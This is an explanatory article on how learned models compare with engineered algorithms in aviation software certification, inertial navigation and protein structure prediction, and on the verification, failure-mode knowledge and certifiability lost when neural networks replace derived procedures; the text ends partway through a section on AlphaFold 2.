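# Where learned models beat engineered algorithms, and what that costs in assurance

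## What is assurance, and what changes when an algorithm is learned?

Most software that controls machines or makes scientific predictions began as a procedure that people wrote from physics, mathematics or explicit rules. In several fields, including inertial navigation, protein structure prediction, control and weather forecasting, models learned from data now outperform such procedures, some of which took specialists decades to develop. The learned models often lack all three things that the older procedures came with: a traceable design, a list of known ways to fail and, in regulated industries, an accepted route to approval.

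An airliner burns the least fuel at an altitude that depends on its weight, the air temperature and the wind, and that altitude rises as the aircraft gets lighter. Suppose engineers want a cockpit tool that recommends a cruise altitude to the pilot. They can build it on an aircraft performance model made up of equations for lift and drag and tables of engine fuel flow. The program calculates the fuel burned per kilometre over the ground at each altitude within reach and recommends the altitude with the lowest figure. This is an **engineered algorithm**, a procedure that people derived from physics, mathematics or explicit rules and can justify step by step.

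Alternatively, the engineers can run the performance model in the office on a few hundred thousand combinations of weight, temperature and wind, record the answers, and train a neural network to reproduce them. A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions with simple nonlinear functions in between. Its multipliers, called weights, start out random. The computer compares the network's output with the recorded answer, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. The result is a **learned model**, a function (usually a neural network) whose numerical parameters were fitted to data by a computer rather than written by a person.

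The avionics maker Collins Aerospace has built an altitude tool as a compact network in place of a heavier computation (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*). For a function this simple, the only benefit of learning is that it saves memory or computing time, according to *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023).

The engineered tool and the learned one might agree closely on every case anyone has tried, but we still need a reason to rely on either of them in the cases nobody has tried. **Assurance** is justified confidence, based on evidence others can inspect, that a system will do what it must and avoid what it must not do. The *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, uses the term in much the same way, to cover all the activities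 and documents that justify calling the risks acceptable.

### How conventional software earns trust

Aviation has the most explicit routine for producing this evidence. It starts with hazard analysis, in which engineers work out what happens if each function of the aircraft stops or gives a wrong result, and grade the worst credible outcome. For example, a bad altitude recommendation wastes some fuel and the pilot can ignore it, while a wrong command to the elevators can destroy the aircraft.

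Engineers next write the requirements as testable sentences that use the word "shall". One for the altitude tool might be that it shall never recommend an altitude above the aircraft's ceiling at its current weight. Engineers split each requirement into more detailed ones until a programmer can write code from them, and they record which requirement each piece of code serves. They use this record, called traceability, to find requirements that have no code, which are missing features, and code that serves no requirement. Somebody has to explain or remove that code because it may do something nobody intended. Other engineers then review the requirements, the code and the links between them.

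**Verification** means showing that an implementation meets its stated requirements, by review, analysis, test or proof. Testers derive their tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which is the share of the program's statements and branches that the tests ran. If a branch never ran, either a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the branch shouldn't be there. *AFE 87* (Redman, Ward and Carrico, 2020), a study by aircraft makers, avionics firms, the FAA and NASA, attributes the strength of this method to combining requirements-based tests with a design that people can inspect. Together, these support the claim that the software does what its designers intended and nothing else.

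Engineers also catalogue **failure modes**, the specific ways a system can go wrong, each with its cause and effect. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they examine the system part by part. For example, they might note that a temperature sensor stuck at a cold reading would make the altitude tool recommend too high a level, and that comparing its reading with a second sensor's would catch the fault. In a fault tree, they start from an unwanted event and work back to the combinations of faults that could produce it. All this evidence goes to the regulator. **Certification** is a competent authority's formal finding that a system meets the rules for its use.

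### Assurance levels and failure rates

The severity grade from the hazard analysis determines how much of this work engineers must do. Aviation expresses this requirement as a **design assurance level (DAL)**, a grade from A to E that sets how rigorous development must be. The severity grade also limits how often the failure may happen.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable average rate |
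|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion flight hours |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| E | No safety effect | None set |

A billion hours is about 114,000 years. Regulators call the top row "extremely improbable", which the training firm Sassofia (2024) explains as a failure nobody expects in the entire service life of all aircraft of one type. The FAA gives guidance on calculating these hourly averages in *AC 25.1309-1B*, its circular on the safety of aircraft systems.

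Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that engineers divide the table's numerical target among the hardware parts, which wear out and break at measurable rates. The standards for software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and demand rigour in proportion to the hazard, so level A does not guarantee that software fails less than once in a billion hours. The underlying assumption, according to Redman and colleagues, is that a rigorous enough process leaves no design error that matters. They consider this arguably justified by how well the process has worked for conventional code. Confidence in flight software therefore depends on the process, and a technology that makes the process meaningless removes the basis for that confidence.

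How much assurance a learned algorithm gives up depends on the software level. At level D, Cofer notes, engineers already treat software as a black box. They test it against its requirements, look very little at how it works inside, and do nothing specific about unintended functions. A learned altitude tool therefore gives up little of the assurance required of an engineered one at level D, but much more at level A.

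### Where a trained network breaks the chain

The general requirement at the top of the chain, such as "Recommend the altitude with the lowest fuel burn", is the same whether engineers write the function or a model learns it. Engineers would normally derive detailed requirements from the general one and justify each of them. With a learned model, the FAA writes, "those links are broken". Training examples take the place of the detailed requirements that the designer would have derived.

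This is tolerable for the altitude tool because the performance model still exists, and engineers can run it on any new case to check the network's answer. Most interesting uses of learning have no such reference. Redman and colleagues ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. Nobody can write one, which is why people turned to learning in the first place. A set of labelled photographs is a poor substitute because it may be incomplete or unrepresentative, and nothing in it would reveal that. If the dataset is the specification, then no dataset can ever be wrong, so engineers need an independent statement of what the function is for before they can call the data bad.

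Traceability is also lost, because no single weight in the network serves a particular requirement, and nearly every output depends a little on each weight. Engineers can print out all the weights and connections, but these do not describe the intended behaviour, so reviewers have nothing to review. Reviewers can inspect the training data, but human judgment is an uncertain guide there too, because networks sometimes change their output in response to differences too slight for a person to see. Structural coverage also stops distinguishing thorough testing from poor testing, because a single test case can exercise an entire network and score 100%, as Bezzecchi and colleagues point out.

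A learned network may also behave in unintended ways on inputs that differ from its training data. Engineers call the conditions under which a system is meant to work its **operational design domain**. For the altitude tool, this would be a range of weights, temperatures and winds. Cofer lists three places to look for unintended behaviour: between training examples, where the network has to interpolate; very close to an example, where a small disturbance of the input might change the output sharply; and near the edge of the domain. Beyond the edge, nothing constrains the network. The engineered tool's fuel tables also have limits, but a person chose those limits and can make the program refuse to go past them. The network will return an altitude for any numbers, including a negative weight, unless someone adds a separate check.

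This also undermines the failure catalogue. An engineer can reason about a stuck sensor because each part of an engineered system has a function, and can fail to perform it in recognisable ways. A single weight in a learned model has no function of its own, so an engineer can't reason about its failures in the same way. The FAA warns that the anomalous behaviour of a learned component may not be identified, "or even identifiable", in which case the analyst may have no failures to list. The FAA's roadmap suggests extensive stress testing as one way to address this.

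Conventional assurance also leaves gaps in the evidence, but its method gives engineers somewhere to look for them, which is harder to do with a learned model. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, argues that much of what makes software fit for its purpose never reaches the written requirements, so code can meet its specification and still be wrong for the job. Ordinary software can also have errors in its data. Shaw's example is the outage of July 2024, when the security firm CrowdStrike sent out a flawed configuration file that brought down 8.5 million Windows systems, months after the firm had validated the code that read the file.

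### What stays the same

A network that stops learning before it enters service is a fixed formula. In *Certifying the Future*, Evans (2025) quotes Kyle Ford, an engineer at Collins: "Same input, same output every time." The FAA calls such a network "learned AI" and distinguishes it from "learning AI", which keeps changing in operation. The agency treats learning AI as a research topic.

Repeatability is useful, but it is a different thing from being right. Call the network *f* and the true function it should reproduce *g*. If *f* gives a wrong answer for some input *x*, it will give that wrong answer every time *x* comes up. The randomness is all in which inputs come up, so Pai defines the failure probability of a learned model as the total probability of the inputs it gets wrong:

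P(failure) = Σₓ 1[f(x) ≠ g(x)] · P(x)

The bracketed term is 1 where the network is wrong and 0 where it is right. Suppose the altitude network errs on extremely hot days and only then, and was trained on cases from a northern airline that sees such days on one flight in 10,000. Its failure probability there is 0.0001. If an airline in the Gulf installs the same network and sees such days on one flight in 50, the failure probability is 0.02, which is 200 times higher with the same weights. This is an example of **distribution shift**, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The failure rate of any learned model therefore depends on both the model and the conditions in which it is used.

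The formula does make it possible to derive a numerical requirement for the component from the safety target, which was never possible with conventional software. Pai gives the example of a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft nears a "no entry" sign. The safety assessment allows the detector to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The detector gets twelve images of the sign and must spot it in at least six, so a failure takes at least seven misses. If every image has the same independent chance of a miss, the binomial formula shows that the system meets its target as long as that chance stays below about 12%, so a network that misses one image in ten is good enough. Pai defends the independence assumption, but the result depends heavily on it, and water on the lens that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next eleven.

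Copies of a network do not protect against this kind of error, because three computers running the same network give the same wrong answer. Copies of conventional software also share their errors, but Redman and colleagues observe that designers can run copies on separate hardware because they trust the development process to have removed the errors beforehand.

The code that runs the network on board is ordinary software. Its requirements are exact (multiply these numbers, add those, apply this function), and programmers can trace, review and test it under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software that US and European regulators both accept. This work shows that the aircraft computes the network its designers trained, but not that the network is a good one. Someone also has to confirm that the small processor in the aircraft gives the same results as the large machines used in training,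 because the two environments can differ subtly, as Bezzecchi and colleagues warn.

Engineers can use data to design a system without making it harder to assure, as long as people can still analyse the system that flies. Redman and colleagues, for example, describe using machine learning to tune the feedback settings of a conventional flight controller. Once the engineers fix those settings, they can check the controller's stability margins as they always have, and the assurance argument does not depend on how the settings were learned.

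### The three losses and the 2021 statement of concerns

Replacing an engineered algorithm with a learned model can therefore mean losing three things. The first is verification, because there are no detailed requirements to check the inside of the model against. The second is knowledge of failure modes, because nobody can list in advance the ways the model goes wrong or say what causes them. The third is certifiability, because an authority can approve only what an applicant can demonstrate by an accepted method, and the accepted methods assume traceable designs. Not all three losses matter in every application. A weather service, for example, can lose the first two but be unaffected by the third, because its forecasts need no certificate.

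In April 2021, aviation's standards bodies published their first formal analysis of where existing standards fall short for machine learning. It was the first product of a joint committee formed in 2019 by SAE International, which publishes engineering standards for aircraft and cars, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics. The document is a statement of concerns with two catalogue numbers, AIR6988 and ER-022. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviews the existing standards for aerospace software, hardware and systems, assesses whether they are compatible with a typical machine learning project, and outlines what a new standard would need. In its notice of *ER-022* (2021), EUROCAE calls the document a "gap analysis" of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used". A year earlier, Redman and colleagues had similarly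 judged the existing guidance necessary but insufficient.

The committee later condensed its argument into one slide of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). The slide contrasts design by humans for humans, with source code they can trace to functional requirements, with a design that a machine developed, which people cannot directly understand or trace to what the aircraft needs. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the statement's other concerns, which include whether the training data are sufficient, how to minimise unintended behaviour, and how to combine a component that has statistical performance measures with a conventional system built around deterministic ones.

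To fill the gaps that a gap analysis finds, engineers have proposed more testing, **formal verification** (a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set), and **runtime monitors** (separate components that watch a system in operation and intervene when it is about to break a limit). They can combine these in a **safety case**, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Redman and colleagues saw promise in safety cases in 2020, but reported that industry had no accepted, credible way to argue how much confidence a safety case deserves.

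## What is gained and lost in inertial navigation?

An inertial navigator works out its position from its own motion, without satellites, radio beacons or a camera. Aircraft and submarines have relied on this method for decades. Its sensor, the inertial measurement unit (IMU), combines gyroscopes, which measure rotation rate, with accelerometers, which measure acceleration. Nearly every smartphone contains a cheap version. An engineered algorithm turns the readings into a position, and engineers can calculate how wrong that position will be, which is an unusual strength as evidence for assurance.

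In a strapdown system, engineers fix the IMU rigidly to the vehicle, so its axes turn whenever the vehicle turns. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Large-scale Shared Bikes with Inertial Motion Learning in GNSS Blocked Environments*, set out the calculation. The computer adds up the rotation rates to get the attitude, meaning the direction in which the vehicle points. It uses the attitude to rotate the accelerometer readings into a fixed world frame, and there it removes gravity, which an accelerometer cannot tell apart from acceleration. It then integrates the result once to get velocity and again to get position. If R is the rotation from vehicle to world, f the accelerometer reading and g the gravity vector, each time step Δt updates velocity v and position p like this:

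v(t + Δt) = v(t) + (R f + g) Δt

p(t + Δt) = p(t) + v(t) Δt + ½ (R f + g) Δt²

### How small sensor errors grow

Suppose an accelerometer reads too high by a constant amount b, its bias. Integrating its readings once produces a velocity error of bt after time t, and integrating again produces a position error of bt²/2. A bias of 0.01 m/s², about a thousandth of gravity, therefore gives a position error of 18 m after one minute and 1.8 km after ten.

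A gyroscope bias w makes the computed attitude wrong by an angle wt (in radians) after t seconds, so the computer removes gravity in slightly the wrong direction. This leaves a false horizontal acceleration of about gwt, where g is now the strength of gravity, and integrating twice gives a position error of about gwt³/6. A bias of 10 degrees per hour produces an error of 17 m after one minute and 17 km after ten. (Both formulas hold for minutes rather than hours, because over longer periods the Earth's curvature changes how the errors grow.) This cubic growth is why *DINS-IO* (Qiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls pure integration with low-cost sensors unusable beyond a few seconds.

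These formulas make up an error budget, which is the assurance that the engineered method offers. Engineers can work backwards from the accuracy they need to the sensor error they can tolerate. If a vehicle must know its position to within 100 m after ten minutes without outside help, the accelerometer bias has to stay below about 0.0006 m/s², and a technician can measure that on a bench before anyone installs the sensor. Other errors, such as a wrong scale factor, depend on how the vehicle moves, but each has its own term in the budget. The budget correctly predicts that a cheap sensor will give very poor accuracy.

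Engineers also limited the drift by using facts about how people and vehicles move. In a zero-velocity update, software for a shoe-mounted sensor detects the instant in each step when the foot rests on the ground. The true velocity is then zero, so the software removes any velocity it has accumulated as error. A step counter avoids double integration by detecting each step, estimating its length and heading, and adding up the steps. Software for cars can assume that the car doesn't slide sideways or leave the road.

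Each of these corrections works only for the kind of motion it assumes, but the assumption fits in one sentence, so an engineer can list the situations that break it. The zero-velocity update can fail on an escalator, because the foot is at rest on a moving step, and the rule about cars fails on ice.

### Predicting motion from short windows

Learned inertial odometry replaces the double integration with a neural network. The network takes a short window of readings, often one second long, and predicts how far the sensor moved in that time, or its average velocity. Software then adds up the predictions to build the path. Because only one summation remains, errors build up much more slowly. If every one-second prediction were wrong by 5 cm in the same direction, the path would be off by 30 m after ten minutes. If the errors were random and independent, they would mostly cancel, leaving an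 error of about 1.2 m. The accelerometer bias in the earlier example produced an error of 1.8 km in the same time.

A network that predicts a walker's speed has learned how the rhythm and force of footsteps vary with speed in the people who supplied the training data. Mechanics does not provide this information, because an accelerometer on a smoothly moving body gives the same reading at walking pace as at motorway speed. Qiao and colleagues trained a network without position labels, requiring only that its velocities agree with the accelerometer readings under the strapdown equation, which leaves the starting velocity unknown. On headset recordings, the network got the direction of travel right to within 20 degrees on average, but its speeds needed calibration from a few labelled paths.

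*Differentiable Filtering for Inertial Odometry* (Gu and Zou, 2026) traces the method to IONet (2018), a recurrent network that predicted the distance and change of heading in each window of sensor data. RoNIN (2020) compared several network designs for predicting horizontal motion. Both chained their predictions together with no way to correct a bad one.

*TLIO* (2020), short for tight learned inertial odometry, instead fed the predictions into a Kalman filter, a standard engineered algorithm for combining uncertain estimates. The filter holds a best estimate of position, velocity, attitude and sensor biases, together with a covariance, a matrix that records how uncertain each one is and how their errors are related. Between predictions, the filter moves its estimate forward with the strapdown equations. When the network supplies a displacement, the filter shifts its own estimate towards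 it by a fraction called the gain. In one dimension the gain is

K = P / (P + R)

where P is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the filter's estimate and R is the variance of the network's prediction. Suppose the filter's estimate is that the wearer moved 1.5 m, with a standard deviation of 0.3 m, and the network predicts 1.2 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The gain is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9, so the filter settles on 1.23 m.

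TLIO's network predicts R as well as the displacement. Nobody can label a recording with the correct uncertainty, so the network has to learn it indirectly, by minimising a loss that in one dimension is

e² / 2R + ½ ln R

where e is the error in the predicted displacement. The first term penalises a small R when the error is large, and the second penalises a large R in all cases. For a group of similar windows, the loss is lowest when R equals the average squared error in that group. In TLIO's tests, this learned covariance gave better results than a constant one that engineers had tuned by hand, and the filter beat simple chaining with every network tried.

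### How much accuracy has improved

Most benchmarks in this field record people on foot. *GNIO* (Feng, Yin et al., 2026) describes the main ones. OxIOD contains phone recordings of walking, running and pushing a trolley. For RoNIN, 100 people carried phones in a hand, pocket or bag. The TLIO dataset comes from a virtual-reality headset worn indoors, including on stairs. Researchers usually report the absolute trajectory error, which is the typical distance between the estimated and true positions over a whole path.

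Feng and colleagues also rebuilt the zero-velocity update inside a network. An ordinary network tends to predict a small displacement when the wearer is standing still, and these errors add up. Their network has a gate that can scale the displacement towards zero, and they report a 60% lower trajectory error on OxIOD. But the gate learns from data when to close, so nobody can state its condition in a sentence, as they could for the original rule.

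TLIO trains its network to predict displacements and only then connects it to the filter, whereas Gu and Zou's system, DFIO, trains its network through the filter. Because the filter's update is differentiable, the computer can calculate how a small change in the network's output would alter the final position, and adjust the network to reduce the final error. On 15 paths held out from the TLIO dataset, the mean error was 2.66 m when a network's displacements were chained without a filter, 1.96 m for TLIO and 1.70 m for DFIO. DFIO was more accurate than TLIO over one-second intervals on all 15 paths, but over the whole path on only 6. The 95% confidence interval for its mean advantage over whole paths runs from 0.92 m better to 0.29 m worse, so that gain could be chance.

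The gain over classical inertial navigation is much larger and much less doubtful. DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, needs to know where customers leave its shared bicycles, even where buildings and flyovers block satellite signals. Liu and colleagues, several of whom work at DiDi, recorded about 400 rides of two to three minutes each. They trained several networks on some of the rides and compared them with classical dead reckoning on the rest.

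| Method | Mean error in the training area (m) | Mean error in a new area (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Classical dead reckoning | 72.2 | 63.0 |
| IONet | 20.0 | 18.5 |
| RoNIN | 18.2 | 17.2 |
| EqNIO | 17.4 | 13.4 |
| AirIO | 17.2 | 13.3 |
| MTIMNet (Liu and colleagues) | 14.9 | 11.5 |

IONet, the oldest network in the table, removes most of the error, and the later designs remove some of what remains. The result also held on ordinary rides by about 100 customers, where dead reckoning was off by 51 m and the new network by 17 m.

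Liu and colleagues added a traditional, hand-engineered correction based on pedalling. A rider pushes harder at some points of the pedal's circle than at others, so the forward acceleration rises and falls with the pedalling. If the software finds a pedalling period T, it can calculate the speed as v = 2πrn/T, where r is the wheel radius and n is the number of wheel turns per pedal turn. With a 0.3 m wheel, two wheel turns per pedal turn and a period of 1.2 seconds, the bicycle is moving at 3.1 m/s. The software can't calculate a speed without a steady rhythm, for instance when the rider is coasting, and it produced one only half the time across the test rides. Combining this calculation with the network still cut the mean error on free rides from 13.5 m to 10.8 m. In the prototype, the bicycle's own computer handles the pedalling calculation but is too weak to run the network, so it sends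 its readings to a server every second.

### When the gait, the mounting or the vehicle changes

The strapdown equations hold for any motion, but a learned model is only reliable for motion that resembles its training data. *RIO* (2021) calls purely supervised learning "notoriously weak under distribution shifts" and notes that all earlier learned odometry methods relied on it. *Neural Inertial Odometry from Lie Events* (Jayanth, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that learned displacement models fail to generalise to new sensor sampling rates or to new motion profiles, such as a different gait or speed. Its method reduces the problem by giving the network a new sample whenever the motion has changed by a set amount, instead of at fixed times. This lowered trajectory error by up to 21%, which is useful but falls well short of solving the problem.

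The clearest evidence concerns how the sensor is mounted. *GINIO* (Kim, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) mathematically rotated the readings in test recordings from the TLIO dataset, as if someone had installed the same IMU at a different angle. The motion stays the same, so a strapdown calculation with the correct starting attitude would give the same path.

| System | Error with normal axes (m) | Error with rotated axes (m) |
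|---|---|---|
| TLIO-style network and filter | 1.7 | 35.7 |
| The same, with randomly rotated training data | 1.8 | 8.7 |
| EqNIO | 1.6 | 76.4 |
| GINIO | 1.6 | 2.0 |

EqNIO was the most accurate system on the normal test and the least accurate on the rotated one, so someone choosing by normal scores would have picked the system that tilting harmed most. Its design uses the fact that turning about the vertical axis does not change the physics of a movement, so it works at any compass heading. However, it needs readings that the software has already aligned with gravity, and tilting the axes breaks that alignment.

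GINIO restricts the network's calculations so that rotating the input by any angle rotates the predicted displacement by the same angle. The proof of this property relies on the network's structure rather than on test results, so it recovers one piece of the lost evidence. However, it covers only a change of axes on calibrated readings. Physically moving a sensor may also change its biases, its vibration and its distance from the centre of rotation.

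Kim and colleagues tested this on a small wheeled robot. They trained the networks with the IMU in one position, then reinstalled it in two new orientations, each turned by 90 degrees. An ordinary network's mean error rose from 0.1 m to 8.2 m, more than twice the distance the robot had travelled. GINIO's error rose from 0.1 m to 0.5 m.

Rotation doesn't always do this much harm. On recordings from a tiny quadrotor drone, the same researchers found that rotating the axes raised an ordinary network's error only from 0.65 m to 0.71 m. The error of AirIO, a network designed for drones, rose from 1.21 m to 1.30 m. The weakness depends on the training data as well as the design, so engineers have to check for it in each application.

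Moving to a new kind of vehicle is a bigger change, and one response is to train on many kinds at once. Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient Odometry via Hierarchical Adaptation*, trained one inertial model on recordings from cars, four-legged robots, drones and people. They compared it with TLIO and three other specialised designs trained on the same data. Its error was 1.5 m on the four-legged robot and 6.2 m on the car, compared with 3.1 m and 7.7 m for the best of the other designs. Variety in the training data itself seems to help, since training on all the platforms gave up to 54% less error on one handheld recording than training on handheld data alone.

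*A Unified Inertial Encoder for Human and Humanoid Motion* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with a humanoid robot. A network trained only on simulated humanoid motion had an error of 5.9 m on the real robot, and adding recordings of people to the training data reduced this to 3.2 m. Both networks were given the true attitude.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their model still struggles in unfamiliar domains. To address this, they continue training it during use, as was done with the earlier TartanIMU model. While the cameras and laser scanner (LiDAR) are working, their position estimates serve as training labels for the inertial network, which takes over when smoke or dust blocks their view. With 45 seconds of driving, the researchers adapted a model from a small vehicle with a top speed of 5 m/s to a full-size all-terrain vehicle that reaches 15 m/s.

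The network that takes over in the smoke is what the FAA calls "learning AI". Nobody tested its weights beforehand, which creates a new difficulty for assurance.

### Whether the predicted covariance gives a warning

These failures would matter less if the network's covariance grew whenever its predictions became unreliable, because the filter would then give those predictions little weight. In the worked example above, suppose the wearer starts walking in a strange way and the network's displacement is wrong by a metre. If the network still attaches a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the filter takes on 90 cm of the error.

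The predicted uncertainty can be accurate on familiar motion. Liu and colleagues found that the true displacement fell inside their network's 95% interval 94.7% of the time, and the true change of heading did so 95.2% of the time.

Unfamiliar motion is harder because of how the network learns R. The loss rewards a correct R only on training windows, so nothing forces R to grow on windows unlike them. *EqNIO* (2024) states that its network estimates aleatoric uncertainty, the noise inherent in the data, but not epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the model's own parameters. Its designers train the network until epistemic uncertainty is very small compared with aleatoric uncertainty, but they can do that only for the kind of data they have.

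The effect of the rotated-frame errors on the filter depends on the covariance. The filter would have followed the bad predictions if the covariance had stayed small, and fallen back on integrating a cheap sensor, which also drifts, if it had grown. Kim and colleagues showed that the design of the covariance matters. They kept the predicted displacements fixed, introduced a 20-degree error in the assumed axes and changed only the form of the covariance. The path error was 1.35 m with a covariance that rotates along with the motion and 1.83 m with a conventional one. Their checks of whether the covariance matched the real errors gave mixed results even on normal data.

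Learned uncertainty estimates have held up in some tests. *MAC-I$^2$* (2026) reports that a learned covariance for an IMU still followed the size of the real errors on held-out handheld recordings, which used a different sensor and different motion from its main drone dataset. RIO trained several networks, called an ensemble, and found that their disagreement matched the distribution of errors. An ensemble may help detect unfamiliar inputs, since networks that agree on familiar inputs may disagree on strange ones. But these results come from particular datasets, and a new gait or vehicle could still lead to a confident mistake. Classical filters can be overconfident too, as *Learned Uncertainty Calibration for Visual Inertial Localization* (Tsuei, Soatto and Tabuada, 2021) found.

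### What the hybrid filter preserves

A system like TLIO keeps more of the old evidence than a network that produces the whole path. The strapdown equations still carry the estimate forward, and an engineer can review them line by line. The filter still tracks the sensor biases as separate quantities with physical meanings. If the network stops supplying predictions, the filter continues by integration, and the error grows at the rate the budget predicts. The filter also provides a check on the network, because the gap between its own estimate and the network's prediction should have a variance of P + R. A gap of many standard deviations means that something is wrong, and the software can reject the prediction. (Such a check is a simple runtime monitor.)

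The old analysis doesn't cover how the network produces its output, however, and using the network also makes the filter's assumptions less likely to hold. Gu and Zou note that the standard update assumes the measurement's error is unrelated to the error already in the filter's estimate. In TLIO and its descendants, the software uses the filter's attitude estimate to rotate the readings before the network receives them, so an attitude error can affect both the measurement and the estimate.

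Successive predictions are also correlated. Feng and colleagues use one-second windows that start a tenth of a second apart, so neighbouring windows share nine-tenths of their data. A filter that treated ten copies of one measurement as ten independent measurements would understate its standard deviation by a factor of about three. TLIO was still most accurate with frequent updates, so its most accurate setting also makes the filter's uncertainty estimate harder to trust.

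Designers can keep more of the analysis by giving the network less to do. *AI-IMU dead reckoning* (2020) uses as its measurement the hand-written rule that a car does not slide sideways or lift off the road, and the network sets only how much weight that rule gets at each moment. *ALIVE-LIO* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned velocity in a LiDAR navigator only when the scanner lacks enough features to fix the position, as in a long bare corridor, and only in the directions it cannot fix. The system ranked first on 22 of 32 test recordings.

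### The bound that aircraft navigation requires

*IM-GIV* (2024) lists accuracy, availability, continuity and integrity as the four measures of aircraft navigation performance. Integrity concerns whether users can trust the position and are warned in time when they can't. The integrity risk is the probability that the system gives hazardously misleading information without raising an alert within the permitted time. The navigation system continuously uses the permitted risk to calculate a protection level, a distance that the true error should exceed only with that tiny probability. Each operation also has an alert limit, the largest error it can tolerate. When the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the crew must not use the system for that operation, even if the position is accurate.

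*Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels for Tightly Coupled GNSS/IMU Integration in Urban Canyons* (2026) describes strict integrity checks in a navigator that combines satellite signals with an IMU. The software treats the protection level as valid only if every consistency test passes and the risk from unmonitored faults stays within the allowance. It then compares a valid protection level with the alert limit.

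A learned covariance falls far short of such a bound. If the permitted risk were one in ten million and the errors followed a bell curve, the protection level would be about 5.3 standard deviations. Liu and colleagues' check on their 95% intervals tested the curve at about two standard deviations, so it doesn't measure how often very large errors occur. A network could pass that check and still make a gross error once in every thousand windows, which would be 10,000 times too often. Gu and Zou's training loss includes a term that keeps the covariance at a sensible scale, but they describe it as a heuristic, not a guarantee of calibrated uncertainty.

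Satellite navigation gets its error bound largely from redundancy. A receiver needs four satellites to fix its position and usually sees more, so it can detect a faulty signal by comparing the positions computed from different subsets. Engineers call this receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (2021) notes that the integrity methods developed for conventional camera navigation do not apply directly to many deep-learning systems, which model a complex relation between the measurements and a stored map.

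Researchers have since adapted the satellite method to one learned landing aid. In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (2026), a neural network finds known points of a runway in a camera image and estimates the uncertainty of each. A conventional geometric calculation then works out the aircraft's position from them. Because the image contains more points than the calculation needs, the software can check the points against each other, detect a bad one and calculate a protection level. The network only locates the points and estimates their uncertainty, so people can still analyse every later step. However, the check relies on inconsistencies between points, so it could miss a fault that shifted them all consistently.

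Learned inertial odometry has fewer estimates to compare, because one IMU and one network give only one displacement for each window. A second IMU with the same network would probably make the same error on an unfamiliar gait. The learned inertial systems described here ran on headsets, phones, bicycles, robots and small drones, and their designers present them as research, not certified equipment. This work does not establish whether any certified navigator uses a learned estimator. An applicant seeking to certify one would need a justified limit on rare, large errors, which the accuracy figures and 95% intervals that researchers now publish do not provide.

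## What is gained and lost in protein structure prediction?

Nobody certifies a predicted protein structure, whereas a learned navigator would need a certificate before it could guide an airliner. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often a few hundred long, and most proteins fold into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what they do. Biologists can read a protein's amino acid sequence cheaply from DNA, but measuring its shape by X-ray crystallography or cryo-electron microscopy can take months or years. A program that predicts the shape from the sequence therefore saves a lot of laboratory work. Since 2020 the best of these programs have been learned models.

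### Energy terms, fragments and docking

Rosetta, the best-known engineered program, relies on the physical idea that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest energy. It estimates that energy as a weighted sum, which in simplified form is

E = w₁E(packing) + w₂E(hydrogen bonds) + w₃E(charge) + w₄E(water) + w₅E(twist)

The packing term penalises atoms that overlap and rewards atoms that fit closely together. The next two terms cover hydrogen bonds and the forces between charged atoms. The water term penalises burying atoms that interact favourably with water, and the twist term penalises chain angles that are rare in real proteins. Specialists fitted the weights partly to data, but there are few weights, and each multiplies a quantity with a physical meaning.

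A chain of 200 amino acids has far too many possible shapes to test them all, so Rosetta builds shapes from fragments of known proteins. For each short stretch of the chain, it looks up fragments with a similar local sequence and swaps them in one at a time. It keeps any swap that lowers the energy, and keeps a swap that raises the energy by ΔE with probability e^(−ΔE/T), where a higher setting of T makes accepting such swaps more likely. Accepting some of them stops the search from getting stuck at a shape that no single swap can improve. If a close relative of the protein already has a measured structure, template modelling is easier, because the program copies the relative's backbone and rebuilds only the parts that differ.

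Drug designers also need to know how a small molecule, or ligand, sits in a protein's pocket. Docking programs such as DOCK3.7 try many positions and shapes of the ligand in a measured protein structure. They score each one by adding up electrical and contact forces, then correcting for the water the ligand sheds.

All of these programs can be wrong, but a biologist can see how. The search may never have reached the right shape, the template may be a poor match, or the docking program may have treated a flexible pocket as rigid. The biologist can also break a bad score into its terms and see, for example, that two atoms collide.

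A score that people can read can still be a poor guide to the correct structure. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested general-purpose AI agents that folded proteins by writing their own code, without any specialised neural network. When an agent had made two attempts at the same protein, feedback from Rosetta and a traditional force field identified the better one barely more often than chance.

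### AlphaFold 2 and the blind tests

AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, first collects related sequences from other species and lines them up in a multiple sequence alignment. The alignment contains indirect evidence about shape, because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often accompanies a compensating mutation in the other. Positions that change together are therefore probably close in space. The network turns the alignment into a table describing every pair of amino acids, including how far apart they are likely to be. It uses this table to produce coordinates for the atoms, then refines them by feeding its output back in several times. It also gives each amino acid a confidence score.

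The learned model predicts a protein's structure from patterns in sequences and known structures, so a biologist who doubts a particular bend in the chain cannot check an energy term to see why the model predicted it.

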